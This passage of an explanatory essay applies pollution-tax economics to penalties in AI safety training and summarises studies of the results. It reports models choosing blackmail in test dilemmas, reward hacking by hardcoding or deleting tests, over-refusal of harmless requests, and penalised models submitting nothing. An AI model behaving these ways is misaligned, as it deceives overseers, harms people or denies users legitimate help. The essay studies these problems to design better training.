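Every example in the second row shows the correct behaviour in a situation much like the test, yet the rate fell by only about a third. Examples that explained the behaviour worked far better. The advice examples matched the best of the others with less than a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma in them. The quality of the answers was crucial, as the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's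 written principles for Claude.

The advice examples also produced the best results on a broader test of misbehaviour. This matters because training on dilemmas similar to those in a test can improve the score on that test without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

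In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To check whether such gains last, they gave several versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. The versions first trained on the documents continued to behave better throughout. This is the best evidence here that temporary support can have a lasting effect. But the later training also favoured safe behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the effect would survive training in which a shortcut earned more reward.

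Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward-hack in training environments that encourage it. They also do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. None of the experiments varied a penalty rate.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

OpenAI's experiment used reinforcement learning, so it is closer to a subsidy on behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes replacing 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that tested 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. The reward depended on criteria, supplied with each conversation, that described a good response and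 the mistakes to avoid. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit to users, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. When the extra conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 14% to 40%.

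To separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. In this case, exposure to situations that call for good behaviour was not enough without a reward for good traits.

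The main drawback was that the model refused more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Some of the extra refusals in the safety tests may be appropriate, but the extra refusals of everyday requests make the model less useful. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, because the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. The model did not become less capable, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

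Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice, to see whether their good behaviour would last. On a general test of misalignment, the model trained on good traits lost 0.08 points and the comparison model lost 0.36. But this time the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Testing penalties and safe examples together

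Neither of these experiments tests a penalty and a subsidy together. Kutasov and colleagues changed the examples without varying a penalty, while the OpenAI researchers combined praise for good responses and criticism of mistakes in one score. Li and Shi came closer in their simulated tasks, because their full method combined a penalty with credit for compliant actions and a few demonstrations.

A direct test would start from two versions of the same model, one trained on safe examples and the other on an equal number of ordinary ones. The developer would then train both versions at the same six values of the penalty rate λ, with three runs per version at each value, for a total of 36 runs.

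If safe examples work like a contribution towards clean equipment, the model trained on them would switch to the careful approach at a lower λ and keep working up to a higher λ. If the examples instead reduced unsafe behaviour by the same amount at every λ, they would still be useful, but the comparison with fixed costs would explain little about why.

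## Limiting the damage to other objectives

The model that OpenAI's researchers rewarded for good traits became safer, but it also refused more everyday requests. Penalties for unsafe behaviour can have the same side effect and also weaken abilities unrelated to safety. Economists have studied when a pollution tax changes only pollution and when it also distorts other things.

### Taxing the harmful good and not its neighbours

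In *Optimal Taxation in the Presence of Externalities* (1975), the economist Agnar Sandmo asked how a government that needs revenue should tax many goods when one of them pollutes. The optimal tax on the polluting good is a weighted average of a part that raises revenue at the least cost to the economy and a part equal to the marginal damage. The formula for every other good has only the revenue part, even for goods that people use together with the polluting one.

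Suppose a car trip is worth 10 to the driver. It costs 4 in petrol, 1 in tyre wear and 3 in damage from exhaust fumes. The total is 8, so the trip is worth making. With a petrol tax of 3, the driver pays the full 8 and still makes the trip. If the government also charged 3 for tyre wear, because driving wears tyres, the driver would pay 11 and stay at home. Drivers of electric cars would pay the tyre tax too, although their cars burn no petrol.

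Sandmo assumed that pollution does not affect what people want to buy and that demand for each good is independent of the others. Shinotsuka and Sumino (2005), in *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, dropped both assumptions and found that the result still holds. Wojciech Kopczuk's paper of the same title shows that it holds whatever other taxes the government uses, provided it can tax the harm directly. Tenhunen found an exception where households differ in two ways and the government has to treat different kinds of household alike. Taxes on goods then have to redistribute income as well as correct the harm, and there are too few of them to do both separately.

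A developer can make the tyre-tax mistake by penalising a topic instead of a harm. Suppose a helpful answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0.2, and a detector subtracts 2 from any answer that mentions explosives. A helpful answer about storing fireworks safely then scores −1, so training favours refusing. If another penalty already covers usable instructions for making a bomb, the topic penalty adds little protection.

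But even a precise penalty can discourage similar harmless behaviour in training. Drivers who face a petrol tax can still distinguish petrol from tyres. A language model uses the same parameters to answer harmful and harmless requests, so training it to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Training may then require an extra reward for answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The equivalent for a petrol tax would be a subsidy for tyres, which Sandmo's result gives no reason to introduce.

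Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *SAVeR²*. They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) to respond safely to harmful requests.

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| Safety training | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| Safety training with a reward for answering harmless requests | 96.1% | 22.3% |

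The extra reward cut wrongful refusals by more than half and reduced safety slightly. The rate of wrongful refusals was still nearly five times the original rate.

### When activity is already too low

Pigou's rule assumes that, apart from the pollution, the firm produces the right amount. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a monopolist already produces too little, because it restricts output to keep the price high. A full pollution tax reduces output further, which can make matters worse.

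Suppose a monopolist can sell x units at a price of 12 − x each. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 3 in damage, and the firm has no cleaner way to make it. To sell one more unit, the firm has to lower the price of all the others, so an extra unit brings in only 12 − 2x. The firm stops where this equals its cost of 2, at 5 units. The last unit is worth 12 − x to its buyer and costs society 5, including the damage, so the best output is 7. A tax of 3 raises the firm's cost to 5 and cuts output to 3.5.

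The table compares this with a market of competing firms, which sell at cost. The last column shows what buyers gain from the product, minus production costs and damage.

| | Output | Price | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, no tax | 10 | 2 | 20.0 |
| Competing firms, tax of 3 | 7 | 5 | 24.5 |
| Monopolist, no tax | 5 | 7 | 22.5 |
| Monopolist, tax of 3 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 18.4 |

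The same tax brings competing firms to the best output but moves the monopolist further from it. Barnett (1980) showed in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule under Monopoly* that the right tax for a monopolist is the marginal damage minus the gap between the price and the revenue added by one more unit, measured at the best output. Here the marginal damage is 3 and the gap is 7, so the right tax is 3 − 7 = −4, a subsidy of 4 per unit.

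Whether a full tax is better than no tax depends on how harmful the product is. If each unit did damage of 8, the best output would be 2 and the right tax would be 6. A full tax of 8 would cut output to 1, which is too low but better than the untaxed 5. In this example, the full tax is better than no tax once the damage exceeds about 6.7. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that these taxes may be useful under monopoly if the loss from weak competition is small.

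A model that already refuses too much is like the monopolist, which already produces too little. Suppose 70 of 100 questions about medicines should get a full answer, but earlier training has left the model answering only 50. A penalty that would bring an overly willing model down to 70 could push this one down to 35. The monopolist restricts output for profit, whereas the model has learned too much caution. Unlike Buchanan's regulator, the developer can correct that caution before adding the penalty. This is an inference from the economics, but it gives a developer reason to measure refusals before raising λ.

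### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Refusals are rare in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of three models with 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of the prompts, and some of the refused prompts may have been harmful.

Refusal rates are higher for requests about sensitive subjects. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,063 such prompts to six models in August 2026. Most were harmless and came from tests of over-refusal, but about a sixth were controversial, so some refusals may have been reasonable.

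| Model | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9% |

Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse borderline but harmless ones more often. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. Wrongful refusals were most common for questions about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and rare for questions about illegal activities (3.3%). A developer who looked only at the average could miss a subject on which the model already refuses too many harmless questions.

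Despite the correlation, safety can sometimes improve without reducing helpfulness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, in tests of coding requests related to cyberattacks, refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. But a month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Better models can apparently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which improves both measures.

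### Strong incentives on what is measured

Over-refusal shows up in tests designed to find it, but other losses may go unnoticed because nobody measures them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. Their best-known example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which can lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

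Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week and, on a fixed salary, happily spends 5 on test skills and 5 on curiosity. The school pays a bonus of b for each hour's worth of improvement in test scores. If moving d hours away from the preferred split costs the teacher d²/2 in dissatisfaction, the teacher moves b hours towards the test. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that the value of the week is the product of the two:

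(5 + b)(5 − b) = 25 − b²

A bonus of 3 raises the time spent on test skills from 5 hours to 8 and improves the scores, but it lowers the value of the week from 25 to 16. The best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work.

The result holds only if the tasks compete for the same effort, because otherwise a bonus for one does not harm the other. The employee must also be willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Where both conditions hold, an employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else.

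A language model's abilities share the same parameters, so an update that raises the safety score can lower other abilities. Training does nothing to restore an ability that its examples and rewards leave out. Unlike the teacher, the model has no preference of its own for keeping up unmeasured work. A very large λ on safety alone is therefore risky in much the same way as a large bonus for test scores.

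### The safety tax on reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a large loss of this kind. They trained a reasoning model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set of examples had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science.

| | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
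|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Examples with short reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Examples with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short examples made the model much safer but halved its accuracy. The "safety tax" is this loss of accuracy, so it is a form of the alignment tax described at the start, not a charge on behaviour. The model learned by imitating the examples, with no reward or penalty, so the result does not show how much a penalty would reduce accuracy.

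Later research suggests that much of the loss came from the style of the examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that a model loses ability when it imitates text unlike its own. They therefore had a smaller reasoning model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original short examples reduced its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten ones reduced it only to 48.7%, while the safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the originals. Rewriting another set of examples raised accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points.

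In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from answers it produced during training. A frozen copy of the model, which also received safety instructions, showed at each word how a safer answer would continue. The method largely removed the loss in reasoning ability, with average scores across five models changing by between −3.7 and +2.5 points. However, on one test of harmless requests, the share refused rose from at most 0.5% to between 7.6% and 20.8%.

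The safety tax also appears in reinforcement learning, though the loss was smaller in the one direct comparison here. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with a single safety score as its reward, its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 61.8%. Their own method kept the average at 64.8%. It mixes reasoning problems into the training and removes the part of any safety update that would make reasoning worse. For example, if moving north improves reasoning and a safety update points 3 steps east and 2 south, the method keeps only the 3 steps east.

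This protection is exact only for very small updates, and it covers only the abilities that the reasoning problems exercise. Wrongful refusals still rose to 47.7%, because answering harmless requests was a separate objective that needed its own reward. We would expect this from Holmström and Milgrom's analysis.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its responses depend too much on how a request is worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when a question about igniting fireworks sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when the same question sounded more suspicious.

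Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers a useful safe alternative. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the rules, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a minor one. The reward is their product:

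r = h × s

This can also be written as h − h(1 − s), so it resembles a penalty whose rate is the helpfulness of the answer. A violation can remove all of an answer's helpfulness score, but no more. The table shows the difference, using invented scores for a request that could serve good or bad purposes. The grader scores the general overview as slightly less than fully safe, although it is harmless.

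| Answer | h | s | h × s | Subtracted penalty, λ = 0.3 | Subtracted penalty, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −4.00 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Subtracting a penalty gives a reward of h − λ(1 − s). If λ is too low, this reward favours the dangerous answer, and if λ is too high, the grader's slight doubt becomes a reason to refuse. Any λ between 0.33 and 3 would favour the overview. Multiplying h by s favours the overview too, without requiring a choice of λ. It also makes false alarms less damaging, because a doubtful score reduces the reward for a helpful answer without pushing it below zero.

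The product gives a dangerous answer and a completely useless one the same score of 0, so training doesn't favour the useless one. It therefore matters that the helpfulness score gives credit for a good refusal. The product also doesn't correct for a grader that misses violations. If the grader recognises only 20% of fully dangerous answers and gives the others full marks for safety, such answers average 0.8, more than the overview scores. A subtracted penalty above 3 would still deter them, although the model would then refuse instead of giving the overview.

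Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse and an otherwise similar one with safe-completions, then compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, its responses were slightly more helpful on harmless and unclear requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because the model gave explanations and safe alternatives instead of bare refusals.

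Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The new model's failures were also milder. A comparison of the released models GPT-5 and o3 gave similar results, but those two differ in many other ways.

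The controlled comparison makes it likely that the new training caused these good results. But the experiment compared the method with training to refuse, not with a subtracted penalty, and the example answers changed along with the reward. It therefore supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the multiplication contributes. Other researchers have since worked on replacing bare refusals, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

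### Narrowing the penalty base

Sandmo's result supports penalising dangerous content rather than subjects that sound dangerous. The filters that companies put around their models give an idea of how much a broader penalty would damage other objectives, although these filters block requests while a model is in use and do not change its training.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments. The filters flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity risks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring risky work in fields such as virology. The next version came in two forms with the same parameters but different filters. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage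 Is in the Table Now*, notes that cybersecurity filters lowered the more restricted form's score by 5.1 points on a test of computer tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers may still deliberately choose a broad base where a missed harm would be severe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version explains that its cybersecurity filters will still block some harmless uses because the model has become more capable of attacks. OpenAI similarly accepts some inconvenience to harmless users of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters block about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests only from users it has flagged as high risk, so most people don't face the extra refusals.

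### Grading penalties by severity

A developer who penalises several kinds of harm also has to keep the penalties in proportion to the harms. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), George Stigler argued that punishment should rise with the seriousness of the offence. A thief who faces the same punishment for stealing $5 as for stealing $5,000 has no reason to stop at $5. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence "marginal deterrence".

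Suppose a coding system cannot finish a task safely. Stopping earns 0, overwriting one file earns 0.8 on average and wiping a folder earns 0.9. With a penalty of 5 for either act, the scores are −4.2 and −4.1. Stopping is best, but a system that has not yet learned to stop is pushed slightly towards wiping the folder. If the penalty is instead 1 for overwriting the file and 5 for wiping the folder, the scores are −0.2 and −4.1. Stopping is still best, and overwriting the file now scores far higher than wiping the folder.

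When detection is imperfect, the average penalties have to keep this order. If the detector catches half of the overwritten files but only a tenth of the wiped folders, penalties of 1 and 5 average 0.5 each, and the model again scores higher by wiping the folder. The penalty for wiping the folder would have to exceed 6 to prevent this.

The safety score in safe-completion training is graded in this way. In a test with 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Stigler's argument would predict this result, though the many other differences between the two models may also have contributed.

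### Measuring each objective separately

A combined score can hide a loss in one objective behind a gain in another. Fu and colleagues summarise safety as the average of five tests, three of harmful answers and two of wrongful refusals of harmless requests. For one of their models, the new method raised this average from an earlier method's 89.9 to 92.9, but wrongful refusals on one of the tests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%.

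A developer should measure at least four things before and after adding a penalty: harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals of everyday requests, and performance on tasks unrelated to safety. Each can have its own limit. For example, the developer could require that the model refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and lose no more than one point on a reasoning test.

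The Lagrangian method uses a separate multiplier for each limit, such as one for harmful answers and another for wrongful refusals. If both multipliers keep growing, the model probably cannot yet distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well enough to meet both limits. The developer then needs a more accurate detector or better training examples, because higher penalties would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

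## Judging whether the strategy has changed

A system may commit fewer unsafe acts because it has learned a safer way to work, because it is doing less work, or because it is avoiding the tasks on which it used to act unsafely. When pollution falls, economists split the fall into three corresponding parts.

### Less production, different products or cleaner methods

Total pollution Z is total output X multiplied by the average pollution per unit of output:

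Z = X · Σₛ κₛeₛ

Here κₛ is the share of product s in total output, and eₛ is the pollution from making one unit. Pollution can fall because firms produce less (X falls), because they switch to less polluting products (the shares κₛ change), or because they make the same products more cleanly (the rates eₛ fall). Economists call these the scale, composition and technique effects.

For example, air pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew substantially, as Shapiro and Walker found in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018). To explain the fall, they matched records of factories' emissions with census records of what the factories made. This gave them the emissions per dollar of output in 1990 for 1,440 products. They then calculated what emissions would have been in later years if those rates had stayed the same.

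Emissions of nitrogen oxides, the pollutant with the most accurate data, would have risen by 20 to 30% if emission rates had stayed at their 1990 levels. Including changes in the mix of products made little difference. Actual emissions fell by almost 50%, so cleaner methods offset the expected rise and account for the whole fall. Earlier studies had used broader industry categories, which could have hidden a shift to cleaner products within an industry. Shapiro and Walker got almost the same answer with 455 industries as with 1,440 products, so there was no large shift of this kind.

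The split shows how pollution fell. To find out why, Shapiro and Walker used an economic model in which firms respond to a tax on emissions, and calculated the tax that would have made firms behave as they did. The United States had no such tax on nitrogen oxides, so this implied tax represents the combined effect of many overlapping regulations. It roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008, while the implied tax on carbon dioxide, which was unregulated, hardly changed. Stricter regulation explains most of the fall in nitrogen oxides. In the model, foreign competition alone would have cut them by only about 5%, and changes in American firms' own competitiveness would have had almost no effect by 2008.

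The model infers the tax partly from the emissions themselves, so if production became cleaner for some other reason, the model could wrongly attribute the change to regulation. The result for carbon dioxide counts against such an alternative explanation, because a general improvement in technology would probably have reduced carbon dioxide too.

### The same split for an AI system

For an AI system, X is the number of tasks it attempts, κₛ is the share of those tasks that are of kind s, and eₛ is the number of unsafe acts per attempt at a task of kind s. Unsafe acts can therefore fall because the system attempts fewer tasks, attempts different kinds of task, or does the same tasks more safely.

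Suppose a coding system receives 600 routine requests and 400 that involve a user's files. Before a penalty is introduced, it attempts all of them and commits 230 unsafe acts. The table shows three ways the penalty could halve that number.

| | Routine tasks attempted | File tasks attempted | Unsafe acts per routine task | Unsafe acts per file task | Total unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 600 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 230 |
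| Attempts half of everything | 300 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 115 |
| Declines most file tasks | 600 | 170 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 115 |
| Works more safely | 600 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 115 |

Only the system in the last row has changed how it works. A developer who looked only at the total could not tell it apart from the other two.

Real systems are likely to change in several ways at once, and the developer can then use Shapiro and Walker's method. Suppose the system now attempts 500 routine tasks and 250 file tasks, with 0.04 and 0.2 unsafe acts per attempt, for a total of 70. It attempts a quarter fewer tasks, which at the old mix and the old rates would have left 172.5 unsafe acts. With the new mix and the old rates, there would have been 150. Of the total fall of 160, fewer tasks therefore account for 57.5, different tasks for 22.5 and safer methods for 80. (Taking the steps in a different order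 would change these figures somewhat.)

Broad categories can mislead here too. If the system declines only the most dangerous file tasks, the rate for file tasks falls even though its methods haven't changed. A developer can avoid this by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task.

When the amount of work rises, as it did in Li and Shi's training on real computer tasks, doing less cannot explain the improvement.

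### What carbon prices have changed

Governments have put a price on carbon through taxes and permit trading. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 articles on 21 of these carbon-pricing schemes. Each estimate compares emissions after a scheme began with what they would probably have been without it.

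On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4%. The reduction was 13.1% for China's pilot trading schemes, 7.3% for the European Union's scheme and 5.4% for British Columbia's carbon tax. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowers the overall average to 6.8%. Nearly half the studies had a medium or high risk of bias in their design, but leaving them out hardly changed the average.

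Schemes with higher prices did not cut emissions more. The Chinese schemes had average prices below $8 a tonne, compared with $20 in the European Union and $18 in British Columbia. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest this is because cutting emissions was cheaper in China and other policies there had done less to cut them already. They still expect a higher price to cut emissions further within any one scheme. Similarly, a value of λ that works for one AI system is probably a poor guide to the value another needs, because the scale of the reward and the reward lost by acting safely differ between training runs.

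The review covers total emissions and leaves out studies of emissions relative to output. It is therefore good evidence that carbon prices reduce pollution, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from cleaner methods.

*Adopt or Innovate* (Calel, 2020) looked at methods directly. The European scheme covers a firm only if it owns at least one plant above a certain size, so two similar firms can face different rules. Calel matched 403 regulated British firms with 446 unregulated ones that had similar revenues, emissions, patents and research spending before the scheme began.

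The regulated firms did not reduce their carbon emissions per pound of revenue compared with the others. The estimate is an increase of 21%, but it depends on a few unusual firms and loses statistical significance when a single pair is removed. The regulated firms did increase their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20 to 30%, but Calel describes these estimates as more suggestive than definitive because few firms patent low-carbon technology.

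Earlier trading schemes had the opposite result. After the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1995, power companies installed scrubbers and bought coal with less sulphur, while patents for sulphur-control technology declined. Calel argues that older regulations had already brought sulphur-control technology to maturity, whereas low-carbon technology still had to be invented.

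Calel's distinction between adopting and inventing is useful for AI training. A penalty may lead a model to use a careful approach it already knew, or to learn one it could not carry out before. To tell which happened, a developer can ask the original model to work carefully and measure how often it succeeds. If the original and penalised models both succeed 7 times in 10, training has changed which approach the model chooses but not how well it can carry out the careful one.

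*Driving innovation?* (aus dem Moore, Brehm and Gruhl, 2025) provides more evidence on invention from a Swedish reform that introduced a carbon tax and a value-added tax on transport fuels. It used the synthetic control method, which combines data from other places into an artificial comparison that resembles Sweden before the reform. Low-carbon patents rose by a large and statistically significant amount relative to this comparison. Fuel price changes of similar size had no significant effect, which suggests that people respond more to a visible carbon tax than to an ordinary price rise. Ordinary training has no counterpart to this difference, because the update depends only on the score.

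A tax can also reduce activity with little benefit to the environment. The Spanish province of Alicante began taxing emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides in 2013, while neighbouring Murcia did not. In research described in IESE Insight's *Emission taxes on companies may undermine investment but not for environmental reasons*, Jacob and Zerwer compared companies in the two provinces. Tax bills in Alicante rose by 7% on average relative to Murcia, and companies cut their investment by nearly 1% of total assets. Carbon taxes in France and Ireland had an effect of about the same size.

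Investment fell about as much in industries that pollute little as in those that pollute heavily, partly because heavy polluters passed the cost on through higher prices. Separate research using satellite images found that nitrogen oxides fell only slightly. A penalty in AI training could similarly reduce useful work on risk-free tasks, so a developer should include them when checking for side effects.

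### An experiment with cheating on programming problems

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most informative AI experiment on whether a penalty changes methods in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on competition programming problems. The model writes a program, gets its results on a set of visible tests, and can revise the program twice. It can pass by solving the problem, or cheat by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Hidden tests show whether the program really works.

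The training reward was

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a detector's score between 0 (honest) and 1 (cheating). The detector, HackTrace, reads the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes, so it adds very little computing time.

To build the detector, Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems, and another language model judged most of them. One label marks any attempt to cheat, and a second marks only cheating that succeeded, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. For example, a model that deletes one failing test and then fails another gets only the first label.

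The choice of label greatly affected detection on problems where the model could edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a cheating attempt a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where guessing would achieve 0.5. HackTrace detectors trained to recognise any cheating attempt scored between 0.96 and 1.00. Those trained to recognise only successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65, because their training data labelled failed cheating as honest. Measuring progress by successful cheating alone risks the same mistake, because successful cheating falls if the tests become harder to cheat on, even if the model tries to cheat as often as before.

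### Results by penalty rate

The table shows results at different penalty rates. Some training problems had a wrong answer in their visible tests, so no honest program could pass them. Jiang and colleagues measured the results on 60 new problems with correct tests. "Cheating" is the share of passing programs that cheated, and "honest" is the share of all attempts that passed honestly. A dash means there is no result for that period.

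| λ | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Cheating, steps 260–360 | Honest, steps 20–120 | Honest, steps 140–240 | Honest, steps 260–360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | – | – | 8.2% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 94.8% | – | 9.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 1 | 29.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 18.7% |

A penalty of 2, which the researchers tried only on problems with correct tests, worked about as well as 10 in the first 120 steps. Across all their settings, penalties of 2 or 10 cut the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%. Some honest programs pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones because of mistakes. Honest programs that also passed the hidden tests made up 16–17% of attempts with these penalties and 3–6% without a penalty.

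With the penalty, the model wrote about three times as many correct programs on the same 60 problems. This is strong evidence that the penalty changed how the model worked, because a model that only did less could not have produced that increase. A developer who watched only the visible tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion, since the share of attempts that passed them fell from roughly 45% to 28%.

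The penalty probably preserved an honest approach more than it taught a new one. Before this training, about 24% of the model's attempts in the larger collection passed honestly when it could not edit the tests. The comparison is rough because the problems differ in difficulty, but it suggests that training without a penalty replaced honest programming with cheating, and that the penalty prevented this. In Calel's terms, the model kept using an existing technology and did not invent a better one.

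Weak penalties failed because they did not meet the deterrence condition. At λ = 0.5, the detector gave programs that passed by cheating an average score of 0.88, so their average reward was 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56. Programs that failed received about −0.08. Cheating therefore still gave a higher reward on problems that the model could not solve honestly. With the detector's average scores, λ would have to exceed about 1.2 to 1.4 to change this.

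Even so, cheating disappeared at λ = 1 when training continued. An honest pass earned about 0.99 at that rate and a cheating pass about 0.11, so training strongly favoured honesty wherever the model could solve the problem. But all 60 test problems had correct tests, so the result does not show what the model did when an honest pass was impossible. Jiang and colleagues could not explain why cheating at λ = 0.5 was more common with HackTrace than with another detector that gave cheating a lower score.

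The results for steps 140–240 may also be an example of the jump described earlier. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 cut the cheating share from 94.8% to 0.7%. The researchers tried no values in between, so the share could instead fall steeply but continuously. Cheating stayed rare at λ = 10, so there is no sign of a reverse switch.

### When the model stops submitting programs

After longer training, models trained with the penalty sometimes submitted no program, a failure that the cheating figures don't measure. In ten runs at λ = 10 on problems with correct tests, about a fifth of attempts at step 360 contained no program. The share varied widely between runs; it was 98% in one and zero in three others. The model trained without a penalty always submitted a program when the researchers checked it at step 120.

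A different detector had a much worse effect. The share of empty submissions rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2%. The model was not cheating at all by then, so a developer who counted only cheating would have considered the penalty a complete success.

False alarms probably caused the collapse. The weaker detector gave honest programs such high scores that they lost about 2 points on average late in the first 120 steps, while passing the tests earned only 1. With HackTrace, honest programs lost 0.05. When the researchers retrained the weaker detector on more complete labels, the collapse did not occur, and honest passes still made up 26% of attempts in steps 260–360.

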